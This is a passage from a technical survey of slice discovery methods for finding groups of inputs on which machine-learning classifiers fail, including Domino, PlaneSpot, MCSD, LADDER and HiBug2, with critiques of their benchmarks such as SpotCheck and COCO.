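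The same effect removes correctly classified films from B. For example, a correctly classified film might look more like B by the same margin of 2, while its label and prediction have probability 0.95 under A and 0.40 under B. This film stays in B at γ = 1 but moves to A at γ = 10. As B gains missed films that look different and loses correctly classified films that look similar, the next round of fitting raises its estimated miss rate, which strengthens the effect. B may end up with a very high error rate and members that have little in common except the error.

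Eyuboglu and colleagues nevertheless use γ = 10, which is less extreme in practice than in the example. They usually reduce the embedding to 128 dimensions, and each dimension adds a term to the log-density, while the label and the prediction add only one term each. Differences in appearance can therefore be much larger than 2. They also tried simply adding the loss to the embedding as one more dimension before clustering, but this often failed to find the error slices, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss.

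Domino fits 25 components and returns those where the predictions differ most from the labels. It scores each component by summing, over the classes, the absolute difference between how often the model predicts the class and how often the class occurs. For component B, where every lung has collapsed and the network recognises 40% of them, the score is |0.4 − 1| + |0.6 − 0| = 1.2. If half of a component were missed collapses and half were false alarms, the score would be zero even though every prediction was wrong, because the labels and predictions would both be split evenly between the classes.

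Eyuboglu and colleagues make slices less likely to mix different types of error by starting with components that each come almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts every combination of true and predicted class. When they started from ordinary k-means clusters instead, the slices mixed error types.

Using the cells of the confusion matrix as the slices is also a surprisingly strong baseline. On natural images, it worked better than Domino for slices caused by a correlation. If a network relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain, so you can see the pattern in a list of all the misses. Domino's clustering was much more useful for rare subgroups and for subgroups with wrong training labels.

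### PlaneSpot: cluster on a two-dimensional map

Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot on the idea that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. For each class, they collect the classifier's activations and its confidence in the correct class. They then compress the activations to two coordinates with scvis, a tool that biologists developed for identifying cell types, and rescale both coordinates to run from 0 to 1. Each image becomes three numbers:

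R = [first coordinate, second coordinate, w × confidence]

A Gaussian mixture then clusters these points. The number of clusters is set by a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra cluster. The weight w plays a role similar to γ in Domino, but confidence is more informative than whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, an image that the classifier gets right with 55% confidence can end up close to one it narrowly gets wrong.

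PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and a cluster of 400 images with 60 errors scores 0.15 × 60 = 9. A cluster of 5 images with 5 errors scores only 1 × 5 = 5. The ranking favours problems that are both severe and common, so a tester who reads only the top of the list may miss a small group on which the model always fails.

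The compression does seem to help. On SpotCheck, the drawn shapes with planted errors, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was about 0.85 with two or four dimensions, 0.66 with eight and 0.53 with sixteen. The type of compression matters too. With PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variation and can separate neighbouring groups less well, the rate was only 0.70 in two dimensions.

### How the groups go wrong

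A common failure is to merge several true slices into one group. Plumb and colleagues checked where each method had put the images from the SpotCheck slices it failed to cover. With PlaneSpot, 57% of these images were in a group that combined several true slices, and 42% were in groups with too many images from outside any true slice. Merging accounted for 36% of the images with Domino and 33% with Spotlight.

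A merged group contains the failing inputs, but the tester has to notice that it holds more than one concept. A tester who recognises only the larger one may fix the model's errors on it and leave the other errors in place. Plumb and colleagues cite evidence that fixing a model's errors on a single slice often makes it worse on others.

In eight of the ten test cases where PlaneSpot merged slices most severely, the true slices were easy to tell apart by eye on its own two-dimensional map, so the embeddings were usually not the cause. The errors may contribute to the merging. If a classifier always misses two kinds of square, both kinds have the same label, the same wrong prediction and similarly low confidence in the right answer. Only their position in the embedding can separate them, and position counts for less when a method gives errors more weight.

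A method can also split one slice into several. In examples from Domino's own evaluation, the true slice was people wearing glasses, but the returned images showed men wearing glasses. Plumb and colleagues point out that a reader might wrongly conclude that the model has a gender bias. In another case, a model did badly on images of ties without people, and those of cats wearing ties formed a separate group on the map. A tester would have to combine the groups to see the full pattern. Asking for fewer clusters would reduce this splitting but could make merging worse.

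Small and irregular groups are also hard to cluster. Photographs of frisbees without dogs or people appeared as scattered outliers, which do not fit the rounded clusters of a Gaussian mixture. Other groups had no clear boundary. For baseball gloves, the classifier's confidence fell gradually towards a region of images showing people away from a baseball field, but most of the low-confidence images around that region did show a field.

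Spotlight's minimum size, S, strictly limits how much of a spotlight a small slice can fill. Suppose a true slice makes up 0.5% of the data and S is 2%, the value d'Eon and colleagues chose for images. No input can have a weight above 1, so the slice can supply at most a quarter of the required total weight. The rest must come from inputs outside it, and a person looking at the result may not recognise the slice. With a much smaller S, the team found the spotlights too selective to show any common theme.

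The right settings are hard to choose without already knowing the errors. Plumb and colleagues could tune each method on 20 separate test cases because they had planted the errors themselves. The discovery rates changed a lot:

| Method | Setting | Discovery rate at each value |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum size, as a share of the data | 0.5%: 0.49; 1%: 0.88; 2%: 0.88; 4%: 0.48 |
| Domino | γ | 5: 0.48; 10: 0.72; 15: 0.70; 20: 0.60 |
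| PlaneSpot | Weight w on confidence | 0: 0.57; 0.025: 0.95; 0.05: 0.88; 0.1: 0.87 |

Spotlight did equally well on average with minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but the two settings differed clearly in how well they found narrowly and broadly defined slices. A real model may have both kinds of slice, so one setting may not be enough.

Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and raise it when the model does not underperform on them. This advice is practical but relies on the tester's judgement, and someone who keeps adjusting γ until a group looks meaningful may be picking out a chance pattern. Automatic scores can also mislead. GEORGE selects its settings by silhouette score, and on the celebrity photographs the classifier's own activations scored higher than the outside embeddings, even though the outside embeddings found the blond men far more precisely.

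People can also draw the groups themselves on a two-dimensional map, where they can recognise small or oddly shaped clusters that an algorithm would miss. Plumb et al. explored the map for "library", an ImageNet class chosen by a colleague, and found that the classifier was less confident about pictures of library exteriors and single bookshelves. They note that the bookshelf result may reflect a labelling problem, since ImageNet also has a "bookcase" class.

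### Measuring coherence without slice labels

Part of the tuning problem is that coherence usually has no numerical measure unless someone has already labelled the true slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, offers one. The method links each input to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding space, then counts how many of those links stay within a slice:

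MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ q_ij, summed over all pairs i, j in S

Here q_ij is 1 if input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i, and 0 otherwise. If k is 10, a score of 6 means that, on average, six of each member's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice. The measure uses chains of close neighbours, so a long or curved group can score well even if its ends are far apart. Variance, a more familiar measure of spread, would penalise such a group.

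Larger groups have an advantage because the whole dataset always reaches the maximum score of k, so the team compares methods on slices of equal size. The team also reports that compactness was always higher for narrower groups of celebrity photographs than for the broader groups containing them, such as blond men compared with all blond people, while variance sometimes changed in the wrong direction. That comparison must have included some adjustment for size, since under the formula alone no subgroup can score higher than the whole dataset.

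The accompanying algorithm, MCSD, searches for a slice that has both high loss and high compactness. It gives each of n inputs a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ w_i L_i + λ Σ w_i w_j q_ij,  subject to  Σ w_i ≤ αn

where α is the largest allowed share of the data. With λ = 0, the algorithm would simply return the inputs with the highest losses. With a larger λ, an input also earns credit for every link to others in the slice. A correctly classified film surrounded by missed ones can therefore be worth including, which makes the slice less like a bare list of errors. To find more slices, the user removes the first one and runs the search again.

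The team tested MCSD on 886 models from Domino's benchmark. Each cell below gives mean precision-at-10, followed by compactness.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.32; 4.8 | 0.29; 2.7 | 0.43; 4.2 |
| Domino | 0.36; 4.1 | 0.53; 4.1 | 0.52; 5.5 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.26; 2.9 | 0.18; 1.6 | 0.29; 3.3 |
| MCSD | 0.47; 6.2 | 0.61; 7.8 | 0.61; 8.7 |

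MCSD directly maximises compactness, so its high compactness is not evidence in its favour. Its precision is evidence, because precision depends on slice labels that the objective doesn't use. Compactness and precision rank the four methods in the same order for rare and noisy-label slices, and differ only in the order of Domino and Spotlight for correlation slices. This supports using compactness as a stand-in for precision, but four methods are a small sample. PlaneSpot came last in this comparison but first in the tests that Plumb and colleagues ran, which shows how much such rankings depend on the benchmark.

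In the celebrity photographs, MCSD returned a slice of the blond class on which the classifier was right 33.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the whole class. The pictures sampled from this slice all showed men. Domino's slice had a similar accuracy, 34.6%, but mixed men and women. MCSD also works beyond classification, because it needs only a loss for each input. When it was applied to a pedestrian detector for driving scenes, the images sampled from its slice were all taken at night. The detector's average precision, a standard score for object detection, was 53.8% on the slice and 71.4% overall.

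A text example was harder to interpret. A classifier recognised only 25.2% of the toxic comments in MCSD's slice, compared with 61.2% of all toxic comments. The team asked ChatGPT to compare ten comments from the slice with ten from the whole toxic class, then checked its answer themselves. Most comments in the slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups, and the team concluded that the classifier tends to treat such comments as harmless even when they are toxic. Because the slice was selected by its errors, its low accuracy may exaggerate the problem.

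A high compactness score means that the embedding model places a slice's members close together, but a person may still be unable to name what they share. The score could still help with tuning, for example in comparing the slices that Domino returns at several values of γ. It isn't suitable for choosing the size of a slice, because larger groups score higher by construction, and MCSD also has its own settings, α, λ and k.

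## Describing slices in words and concepts

A discovered slice is a list of inputs, and a tester has to say what they share before collecting new ones for it. A hypothesis states in words which group the tester believes the model fails on, such as "the network misses collapsed lungs without a chest drain." People can write hypotheses by looking through a slice, though their descriptions may be wrong. Several methods produce descriptions automatically, either by describing slices that have already been formed or by starting from words and using them to form the slices.

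### Naming a finished slice

Domino names its slices by comparing them with phrases, which models such as CLIP can also embed. Once the mixture model has formed a slice, Eyuboglu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They average the embeddings of the slice's members, giving more weight to clearer members.
2. They subtract the average embedding of the most common class in the slice.
3. They embed every phrase in a large corpus and return the phrase that points most nearly in the direction of the difference.

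In symbols, with e(t) for the embedding of phrase t, the name is

argmax over t of  e(t) · (z̄_slice − z̄_class)

Without the subtraction, the closest phrase would often just name the class. The text corpus can be separate from the image dataset. For ImageNet, every phrase was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For celebrity photographs, a language model filled the blanks in thirty templates, and for chest X-rays the team used 159,830 texts from radiologists' reports.

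On natural images, Eyuboglu and colleagues counted how often the true name of the slice, or a synonym, came high in the ranking.

| Kind of slice | True name ranked first | True name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy-label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Picking the right name out of thousands this often is far better than chance, and some of the misses probably come from the clustering step, since Domino can't name a slice it hasn't found. But a tester who reads the top ten phrases still has to work out which one is right, and in about half the cases none of them is. Retrieved phrases can also be nonsense, and *HiBug2* cites "a photo of skiing at sandal". The ImageNet corpus contains only single words, so it has no correct name for a slice such as cats wearing ties.

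Slices defined by the absence of something are hard to describe with this procedure. Suppose 80% of collapsed-lung films show a drain, and a drain shifts a film's embedding by some vector v. The class average then contains 0.8v and the average of a drain-free slice contains no v, so subtracting the first from the second leaves −0.8v. Phrases about drains therefore rank near the bottom, but Domino returns the phrases at the top.

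### Comparing right and wrong answers

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, look for the missing attribute directly. They start with the classifier's own activations and train a small projection that maps them into a shared space of images and text. Within one class, they then compute

Δ = (average over correct cases) − (average over wrong cases)

If 90% of the correctly classified films show a drain and 50% of the missed ones do, Δ contains +0.4v, and sentences about drains rank highest. LADDER retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to Δ from radiology reports or image captions. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives only these sentences and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. It also writes several test sentences for each attribute. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to the average of those sentences. Low-scoring images form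 a candidate slice, which counts as an error slice if its error rate is at least 10% above that of the whole class.

For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and the language model proposed tubes as an attribute. Accuracy was about 98% on films that matched the description and 31% on those that did not. The method recovered the best-known example of hidden stratification without labels for tubes.

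The 31% figure probably exaggerates the problem. Ghosh and colleagues report 60.3% accuracy on collapsed-lung patients without tubes for a classifier of the same kind. A low similarity score does not prove that a tube is absent, because LADDER calculates the score from the classifier's activations. If those activations mix evidence for a tube with evidence for a collapse, a film on which the classifier misses the collapse will tend to get a low tube score even if it shows a tube.

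Some of LADDER's hypotheses don't depend on this score. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model patient records and file headers for a set of mammograms, then checked its proposals against the recorded values. The cancer classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and by 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness in the image file, a detail few people would think to mention in a caption.

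LADDER needs suitable text. On natural images, descriptions from a vision-language model worked about as well as captions, but on chest X-rays real reports worked better than generated ones. The direction of Δ favours attributes that help the classifier, so a failure caused by the presence of something, such as blur, would show up only if some sentence described its opposite.

### Listing attributes before searching

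HiBug2 reverses Domino's order. It first has a GPT model list attributes that might matter, covering the main object, the background and the image as a whole. The model finds these by comparing pairs of images for differences and answering questions about what makes the task hard. HiBug2 then chooses a set of tags for each attribute and gives every image one tag from each set. A slice is any combination of tags, such as "white" and "not holding an item", so every slice has a description from the start.

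The search is difficult because there are so many combinations of tags. Twenty attributes with five tags each give 142,500 combinations of three. Adding a tag can never enlarge a group, so when fewer than ten images match a combination, HiBug2 drops it and every narrower combination that includes it. It builds longer combinations only from those that remain. For four attributes, this was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

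On five kinds of bear from ImageNet, HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices for one small classifier and 499 for CLIP. One slice suggested that the small classifier confuses white teddy bears with polar bears. However, a slice needed only ten images and an accuracy 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy. If a model is right 78% of the time, a random group of ten images has about a 5% chance of qualifying. Many of the slices also overlap, so there are fewer separate problems than slices.

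The descriptions appear useful as a whole. In HiBug2, adding training images that matched the worst slices raised the bear classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for the same number of randomly chosen images.

Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, write slices as logical rules. They convert each image into a list of facts about the objects in it, such as shape, colour, material and direction. They then use inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover one set of examples and exclude another. The misclassified images are the examples to cover, and the correctly classified ones are those to exclude. One resulting rule was

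hard(V0) :- contains(V0, V1), dirtbike(V1), north(V1)

One rule classifies an image as hard if it contains a dirt bike facing north. Collevati and colleagues had planted a weakness for dirt bikes by making them extremely rare in the computer-drawn traffic scenes used for training. They did the same with four other vehicles and put each in a different class from a lookalike. Three rule learners together produced 37 rules for the motorcycle class, of which 36 named the dirt bike and 33 also gave the direction. The planted error did not involve direction, so the rules gave a more specific description of where the detector failed.

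The agreement among the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules came from repeated runs on the same validation images with different settings. The check after retraining is more convincing. With 500 new images of north-facing dirt bikes, the share of motorcycles that the detector classified correctly rose from 94% to 99%. For urban bicycles, the most difficult class, one round of new images raised the share classified correctly from 80% to 94%.

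The choice of rule learner mattered too. One found the planted vehicle in all nine weak classes, while the fastest missed it in three. All the learners used a complete and correct list of the objects' attributes, supplied by the program that drew the scenes. For photographs, another tool has to produce that list and may get it wrong.

### Using a classifier built on concepts

Tags from an outside model describe an image but do not show how the classifier represented it. CB-SLICE instead uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can understand and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The concept predictions are activations with known meanings, and Konforti and colleagues use them in three steps.

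First, they look for the concepts with most influence on the wrong answers. For each misclassified image, they set concept i to absent and then to present, and measure how far the predicted class probabilities ŷ move:

T_i = (1 − c_i) · KL(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + c_i · KL(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ)

Here c_i is the predicted probability of the concept, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. Second, they cluster the errors by their scores on the most influential concepts. Two extra terms in the objective favour clusters whose members share both true and predicted concepts. Third, they describe each cluster by the concepts that would most change its membership if altered.

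The tests used four datasets with known error slices. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land, so the model does badly on the exceptions. The table gives precision-at-10 for one of the two ways Konforti and colleagues trained their concept models.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
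| Celebrity photographs | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE had an important advantage in this comparison because the concept lists included the attributes that defined the known slices, such as the background behind a bird, blond hair, or the red ink the team added to some digits. The test shows that the method can pick the right concept from a list that contains it. A tester looking for an unknown failure can't be sure that the list contains the right concept, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy concept labels may weaken the results.

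Concept descriptions are more informative than retrieved phrases because they include the model's prediction for each concept and whether it was correct. In one slice, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so size contributed to the error along with the background. In the digit task, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 in a slice that matched no known error. In other slices, the model predicted every listed concept correctly but got the final answer wrong, which suggested a rare combination, such as two 1s without the red ink.

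Konforti and colleagues judged the newly found slices only by inspection, since they had no list of true slices to compare them with. The explanations apply only to the concept model. A developer with an ordinary network would have to train a separate concept model, which might not fail in the same places.

### Testing whole sentences

Some failures depend on relations between objects, which are hard to express as a set of tags. Zhang and colleagues therefore write each hypothesis in GH-ESD, which is for object detectors, as a phrase or sentence, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some hypotheses from a description of the task. It produces others by sorting captions of image regions into recurring attributes and turning those attributes into sentences.

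GH-ESD then uses a vision-language model to check whether the sentence fits each region. The weight the model gives "yes" relative to "no" provides a matching score between 0 and 1. GH-ESD sorts the regions that score above 0.5 by score, slides a window along them, and fits a line relating score to error within each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

Taking the steepest window makes it easier for a chance pattern to pass. A window may hold as few as five regions. If their scores rise from 0.90 to 0.94 in equal steps and only the last is an error, the slope is 20. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test, requiring a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope test, and the result held after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. This suggests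 that the overall result doesn't depend on the looser slope test.

The evaluation of GH-ESD uses a new benchmark built from about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, and defined 21 slices for each task. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Their precision-at-5 was nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, when both used the same language model.

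Zhang and colleagues replaced the predictions outside the defined slices with correct answers, so the benchmark lacks the other errors that could interfere with a method in a real search.

GH-ESD and HiBug2 differed more in how much a tester would have to read. GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, of which 74% related to a true slice, and together they covered 90% of the true slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% related to a true slice, and together they covered 71%. The language model that wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses also judged these matches, and it may have favoured its own wording.

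Most of GH-ESD's success came from general knowledge about difficult images. Precision-at-10 was 0.62 with only the hypotheses based on the task description, and 0.21 with only those based on captions. Neither source uses the detector's activations, and the method uses the detector's errors only to test hypotheses. This is a good way to find failures that most detectors share, but it seems less likely to suggest a defect specific to one model. In HiBug2's results, the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average across four object detectors, but by only 31% across three image classifiers, which suggests that shared failures are common in object detection.

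### Asking a person to confirm members

People can often recognise members of a group that is hard to define. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* therefore starts with a few examples that a person has marked as inside or outside a slice. A small classifier learns from these examples, using a language model's activations, and selects another for the person to judge. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out. The most effective selection strategies chose examples on which the classifier was least certain.

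The experiments used online comments from a toxicity dataset and activations from Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. On the "disagree" slice, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Slices about an identity, such as women or Christians, were easier to learn than "disagree" or "sad", probably because their comments share more words.

A simple linear classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels on sparse autoencoder features, compared with 81.0% with 3,500 labels on raw activations. A small neural network on raw activations still did best overall, though it needed careful tuning.

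Accuracy can overstate how well a method detects a small slice. If a fifth of the comments belonged to the slice, answering "no" every time would be 80% accurate. The figure also measures only how well the method recognises members of the slice, not whether the toxicity model fails on them. Most importantly, a person must already suspect a particular pattern before the method can extend it from a few examples to a whole dataset.

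### What a vocabulary adds and leaves out

Describing slices in words makes it possible to search for failures beyond the test set. HiBug2 takes a known error slice, replaces one of its tags with the most similar alternative, and predicts that the model will fail there too. On the predicted slices, performance was 7.6% below the overall level for image classification, 34.5% below for pose estimation and 64.6% below for object detection. Asking GPT for likely failures without telling it anything about the model gave drops of 18.4%, 27.2% and 18.0%, so starting from known errors found larger drops in two of the three tasks. Clusters of vectors offer no comparable way to specify a new group to test. Even with a description in words, measuring the failure still requires labelled images of the new group.

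A search through descriptions can find only what its vocabulary can express. A concept model with no concept for red ink could not identify red ink as the cause of an error. LADDER depends on what radiologists write and what captioning models output. Sentences are more flexible than tags, but Zhang and colleagues concede that automatically generated hypotheses may not cover everything. Some groups may have no natural description, such as the vine snakes and analogue clocks that shared a cause of error in the work on influence embeddings.

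Slices can be useful without names. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups test cases for coding agents by measurements from the agents' logs, such as how much an agent moves back and forth between stages of its work. After an update, developers can rerun a few cases from each group to decide which groups to check first, without knowing what the cases in a group have in common. But they need to know this before they can write new test cases for the group.

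It makes sense for testers to start with descriptions, which are easy to check on new data, and then count the errors that no confirmed description covers. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino can create a false sense of security when a model also fails on slices the tools did not recover. If many errors remain unexplained, clustering them without a vocabulary may reveal a group that nobody had supplied words for.

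## How many planted errors the methods recover

Planting errors lets researchers count the slices a method misses as well as those it finds. They choose a group of inputs, train a model to fail on that group, and check whether a slice discovery method returns the group without information about which inputs were chosen.

### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings, each consisting of a dataset, a classifier trained on it, and labels marking at least one slice on which the classifier does badly.

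| Inputs | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Noisy-label slices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

They planted each error by changing the training data. For a correlation slice, this meant selecting inputs so that two attributes often occurred together. If μ_Y and μ_C are the shares of inputs with each attribute and α is the desired correlation, the share with both has to be

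μ_Y μ_C + α √(μ_Y(1 − μ_Y)) √(μ_C(1 − μ_C))

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 portraits show a necktie and 500 show glasses. With α at 0.8, the strongest correlation in the framework, 450 portraits show both and only 50 show glasses without a tie. With α at 0.2, the weakest, 200 show glasses without a tie, so glasses give a network much weaker evidence of a tie.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) work through the strong version with 30,000 celebrity photographs in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. Their classifier correctly rejected 99.1% of all people without a tie, but only 51.9% of the tieless people who wore glasses. (The code printed beside the 51.9% counts wrong answers, so the true value may be 48.1%.) In one of Domino's slices, all ten top-ranked photographs showed someone with glasses and no tie, which the researchers count as a success.

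Each method forms its slices on validation data and then sorts separate test data into them. The scoring is generous in that it compares each planted slice with whichever returned slice matches it best, and a tester with a real model would not know which one that was. Taking the best match also raises the score expected by chance. If a planted slice makes up 10% of the test data and a method returns ten groups ranked at random, the best of them will have a precision-at-10 of about 0.26 on average.

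Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Their definition of success uses a precision threshold β, but they give no value for it, so it is unclear how good a match had to be. The precision figures that Wang and colleagues later published for Domino average about 0.51 when weighted by the number of settings of each kind, which means that on average about half of the ten top-ranked inputs came from the planted slice. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* notes that Domino still misses more than 60% of the slices.

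Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 slices, or 57%. On those from natural images, simply splitting the examples by confusion-matrix cell beat Domino's mixture model, and the same split also did well on X-rays and EEG recordings. So for more than half of the benchmark, a tester might do about as well by reading the false positives and false negatives separately. On the rare and noisy-label slices of natural images, however, the mixture model reached a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice the score of GEORGE, the next best method, when both used the same kind of embeddings.

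Some of Domino's apparent misses may be real discoveries, because a trained classifier can also fail on coherent groups that nobody planted or labelled, and the scoring doesn't count those. This is why Eyuboglu and colleagues also used simulated classifiers. For natural images, these were right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% outside it, with the remaining errors scattered at random. Scores were often higher in this test, but the simulated gaps in accuracy also tended to be larger than those of trained classifiers, so we can't infer how many of the misses were real discoveries.

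### SpotCheck and its two rates

Plumb and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity in SpotCheck by drawing the images themselves. An image may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text on a plain or speckled background, and the objects vary in size, colour and texture. The classifier predicts whether the image contains a square. Six to eight features vary in each dataset, and each classifier has one to three planted slices, each defined by five to seven features, such as a speckled background, a striped square and orange text. The classifiers were almost always right outside the planted slices, so they could have made few other systematic errors.

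Plumb and colleagues measure the results in two steps. A returned group G belongs to a true slice T if enough of its members are in T:

|G ∩ T| / |G| ≥ λ_p

The true slice counts as found if all the groups that belong to it together contain enough of its members:

|(union of the groups belonging to T) ∩ T| / |T| ≥ λ_r

Both thresholds are 0.8 in SpotCheck. A group that belongs to no true slice is a false discovery.

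For example, suppose a classifier has one planted slice of 100 images. A method returns one group of 50 images, 45 of them from the slice, and another group of 45 images, 40 of them from the slice. Both groups belong to the slice, and if they don't overlap, together they cover 85% of it. The discovery rate is therefore 1, although neither group would have been enough alone. Plumb and colleagues count the groups together because a person could look at "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" and conclude that the model has trouble with zebras.

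Four methods were tested on 100 configurations, each with its own dataset, classifier and planted slices, and then on two collections of photographs. The table gives the average rates.

| Method | SpotCheck: discovery rate | SpotCheck: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
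| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The low false discovery rates leave out much of what a tester would have to read. Each method could return ten groups, but Plumb and colleagues counted only as many from the top of the list as were needed to reach the reported discovery rate. If the two useful groups in the example above came first and the other eight matched nothing, the reported false discovery rate would be 0, though 80% of the list would be false leads. Plumb and colleagues used this rule because they had deliberately asked for more groups than there were planted slices, but a tester with a real model doesn't know where in the list to stop.

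The false discovery rate also excludes every configuration in which a method found nothing. With a discovery rate of 0.43, Barlow could have found nothing in as many as 57 of the 100 configurations. Its false discovery rate of 0.03 covers only the configurations where it had some success.

As the number of planted slices rose from one to three, the average discovery rate fell for all four methods and false discoveries became more common. All the methods except Spotlight also found fewer of the narrowly defined slices. Such slices contain fewer images. If each feature takes one of two values with equal chance, a definition with five features fits about 1 image in 32, and one with seven fits about 1 in 128.

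### From drawn shapes to photographs

For the COCO test, Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to detect animals, vehicles or furniture in photographs. They planted broad slices, such as zebras, and narrow ones, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack. They relaxed both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5, so a group could count even if half its images were unrelated, but the best discovery rate still fell from 0.88 to 0.48. They advise against treating SpotCheck's raw rates as estimates of how well the methods would do on realistic images.

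No false discovery rate is available for COCO, because networks trained on photographs probably have natural errors that nobody has recorded.

Errors were planted less reliably here. Plumb and colleagues kept a classifier only if its recall, the share of positive images it recognised, was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted slice than outside. Only 65 of 90 classifiers passed. Narrow slices were harder to plant when there were several, so they made up 54% of the successful slices in classifiers with one planted slice and 40% in those with three. This link between the number of slices and their narrowness could have hidden the effect of either, so the team ran two more sets of experiments, one varying the number of broad slices and the other varying the narrowness of a single slice. Methods again generally did worse with more slices and with narrower ones.

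In these experiments, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a classifier had one broad planted slice, but worse when there were several. Plumb and colleagues point out that Domino's framework tests classifiers with only one planted slice, so its results may be too optimistic for models with several weaknesses.

In the OpenImages test, the classifiers had to tell birds from other animals, and each planted slice was a type of bird, such as chickens. Discovery rates were higher than on COCO, but the test also allowed the groups to miss more of a slice's images, counting a slice as found if they covered at least 30% of it. All the slices were also broad. The four methods ranked in the same order on both collections.

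### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Plumb and colleagues first tried milder ways of planting errors on 50 held-out SpotCheck configurations, then settled on mislabeling every training image in the chosen group.

| Change to the group's training images | Configurations with all the intended errors |
|---|---|
| Every label wrong | 50 of 50 |
| Half of the labels wrong | 36 of 50 |
| 30% of the labels wrong | 5 of 50 |
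| Images left out of training | 0 of 50 |

The last row matters most for unknown failures. In these simple drawings, the network handled groups missing from its training data well enough, even though such groups are an obvious place to expect errors. SpotCheck therefore provides no evidence on how well the methods find errors caused by missing data.

Mislabelling also produces unusually complete failures, so label, prediction and confidence all help to separate a planted slice from the rest of the data. Failures on many known slices in ordinary datasets are less complete. Konforti and colleagues report about 80% accuracy on landbirds photographed over water, a standard error slice in the Waterbirds dataset. A method that weights errors heavily will tend to split such a slice into mistakes and correct answers. This is a good reason to expect lower discovery rates on natural errors, although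 neither benchmark measures the difference directly.

SpotCheck's slices also have unusually clear boundaries. Suppose a classifier fails on every image that contains a circle or a striped object. Its error slices could be correctly listed as "striped" and "circle without stripes", or as "circle" and "striped without a circle". Both lists cover the same images, but if the planted slices were the first pair and both features were equally common, a method that returned the second pair would get a discovery rate of 0. Plumb and colleagues prevent this by rejecting sets of planted slices that can be redescribed in this way.

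Nobody can impose such a rule on a real model. *HiBug2* even states that error slices have no ground truth. In one experiment, repairing a classifier on a single slice also improved its performance on overlapping slices, which suggests a shared weakness. Zhang and colleagues note that a method may split a true slice or merge several, so the share of slices it recovers depends on the rule for matching them. Earlier work has mostly reported precision for this reason.

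Plumb and colleagues tuned the methods on SpotCheck configurations with known answers, which gave the methods another advantage there. They could not tune the methods for each COCO classifier, and they think the settings they used were probably less than ideal. This may explain part of the drop on photographs, but a tester looking for unknown errors could not tune the methods on known answers either.

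### A text benchmark without planted errors

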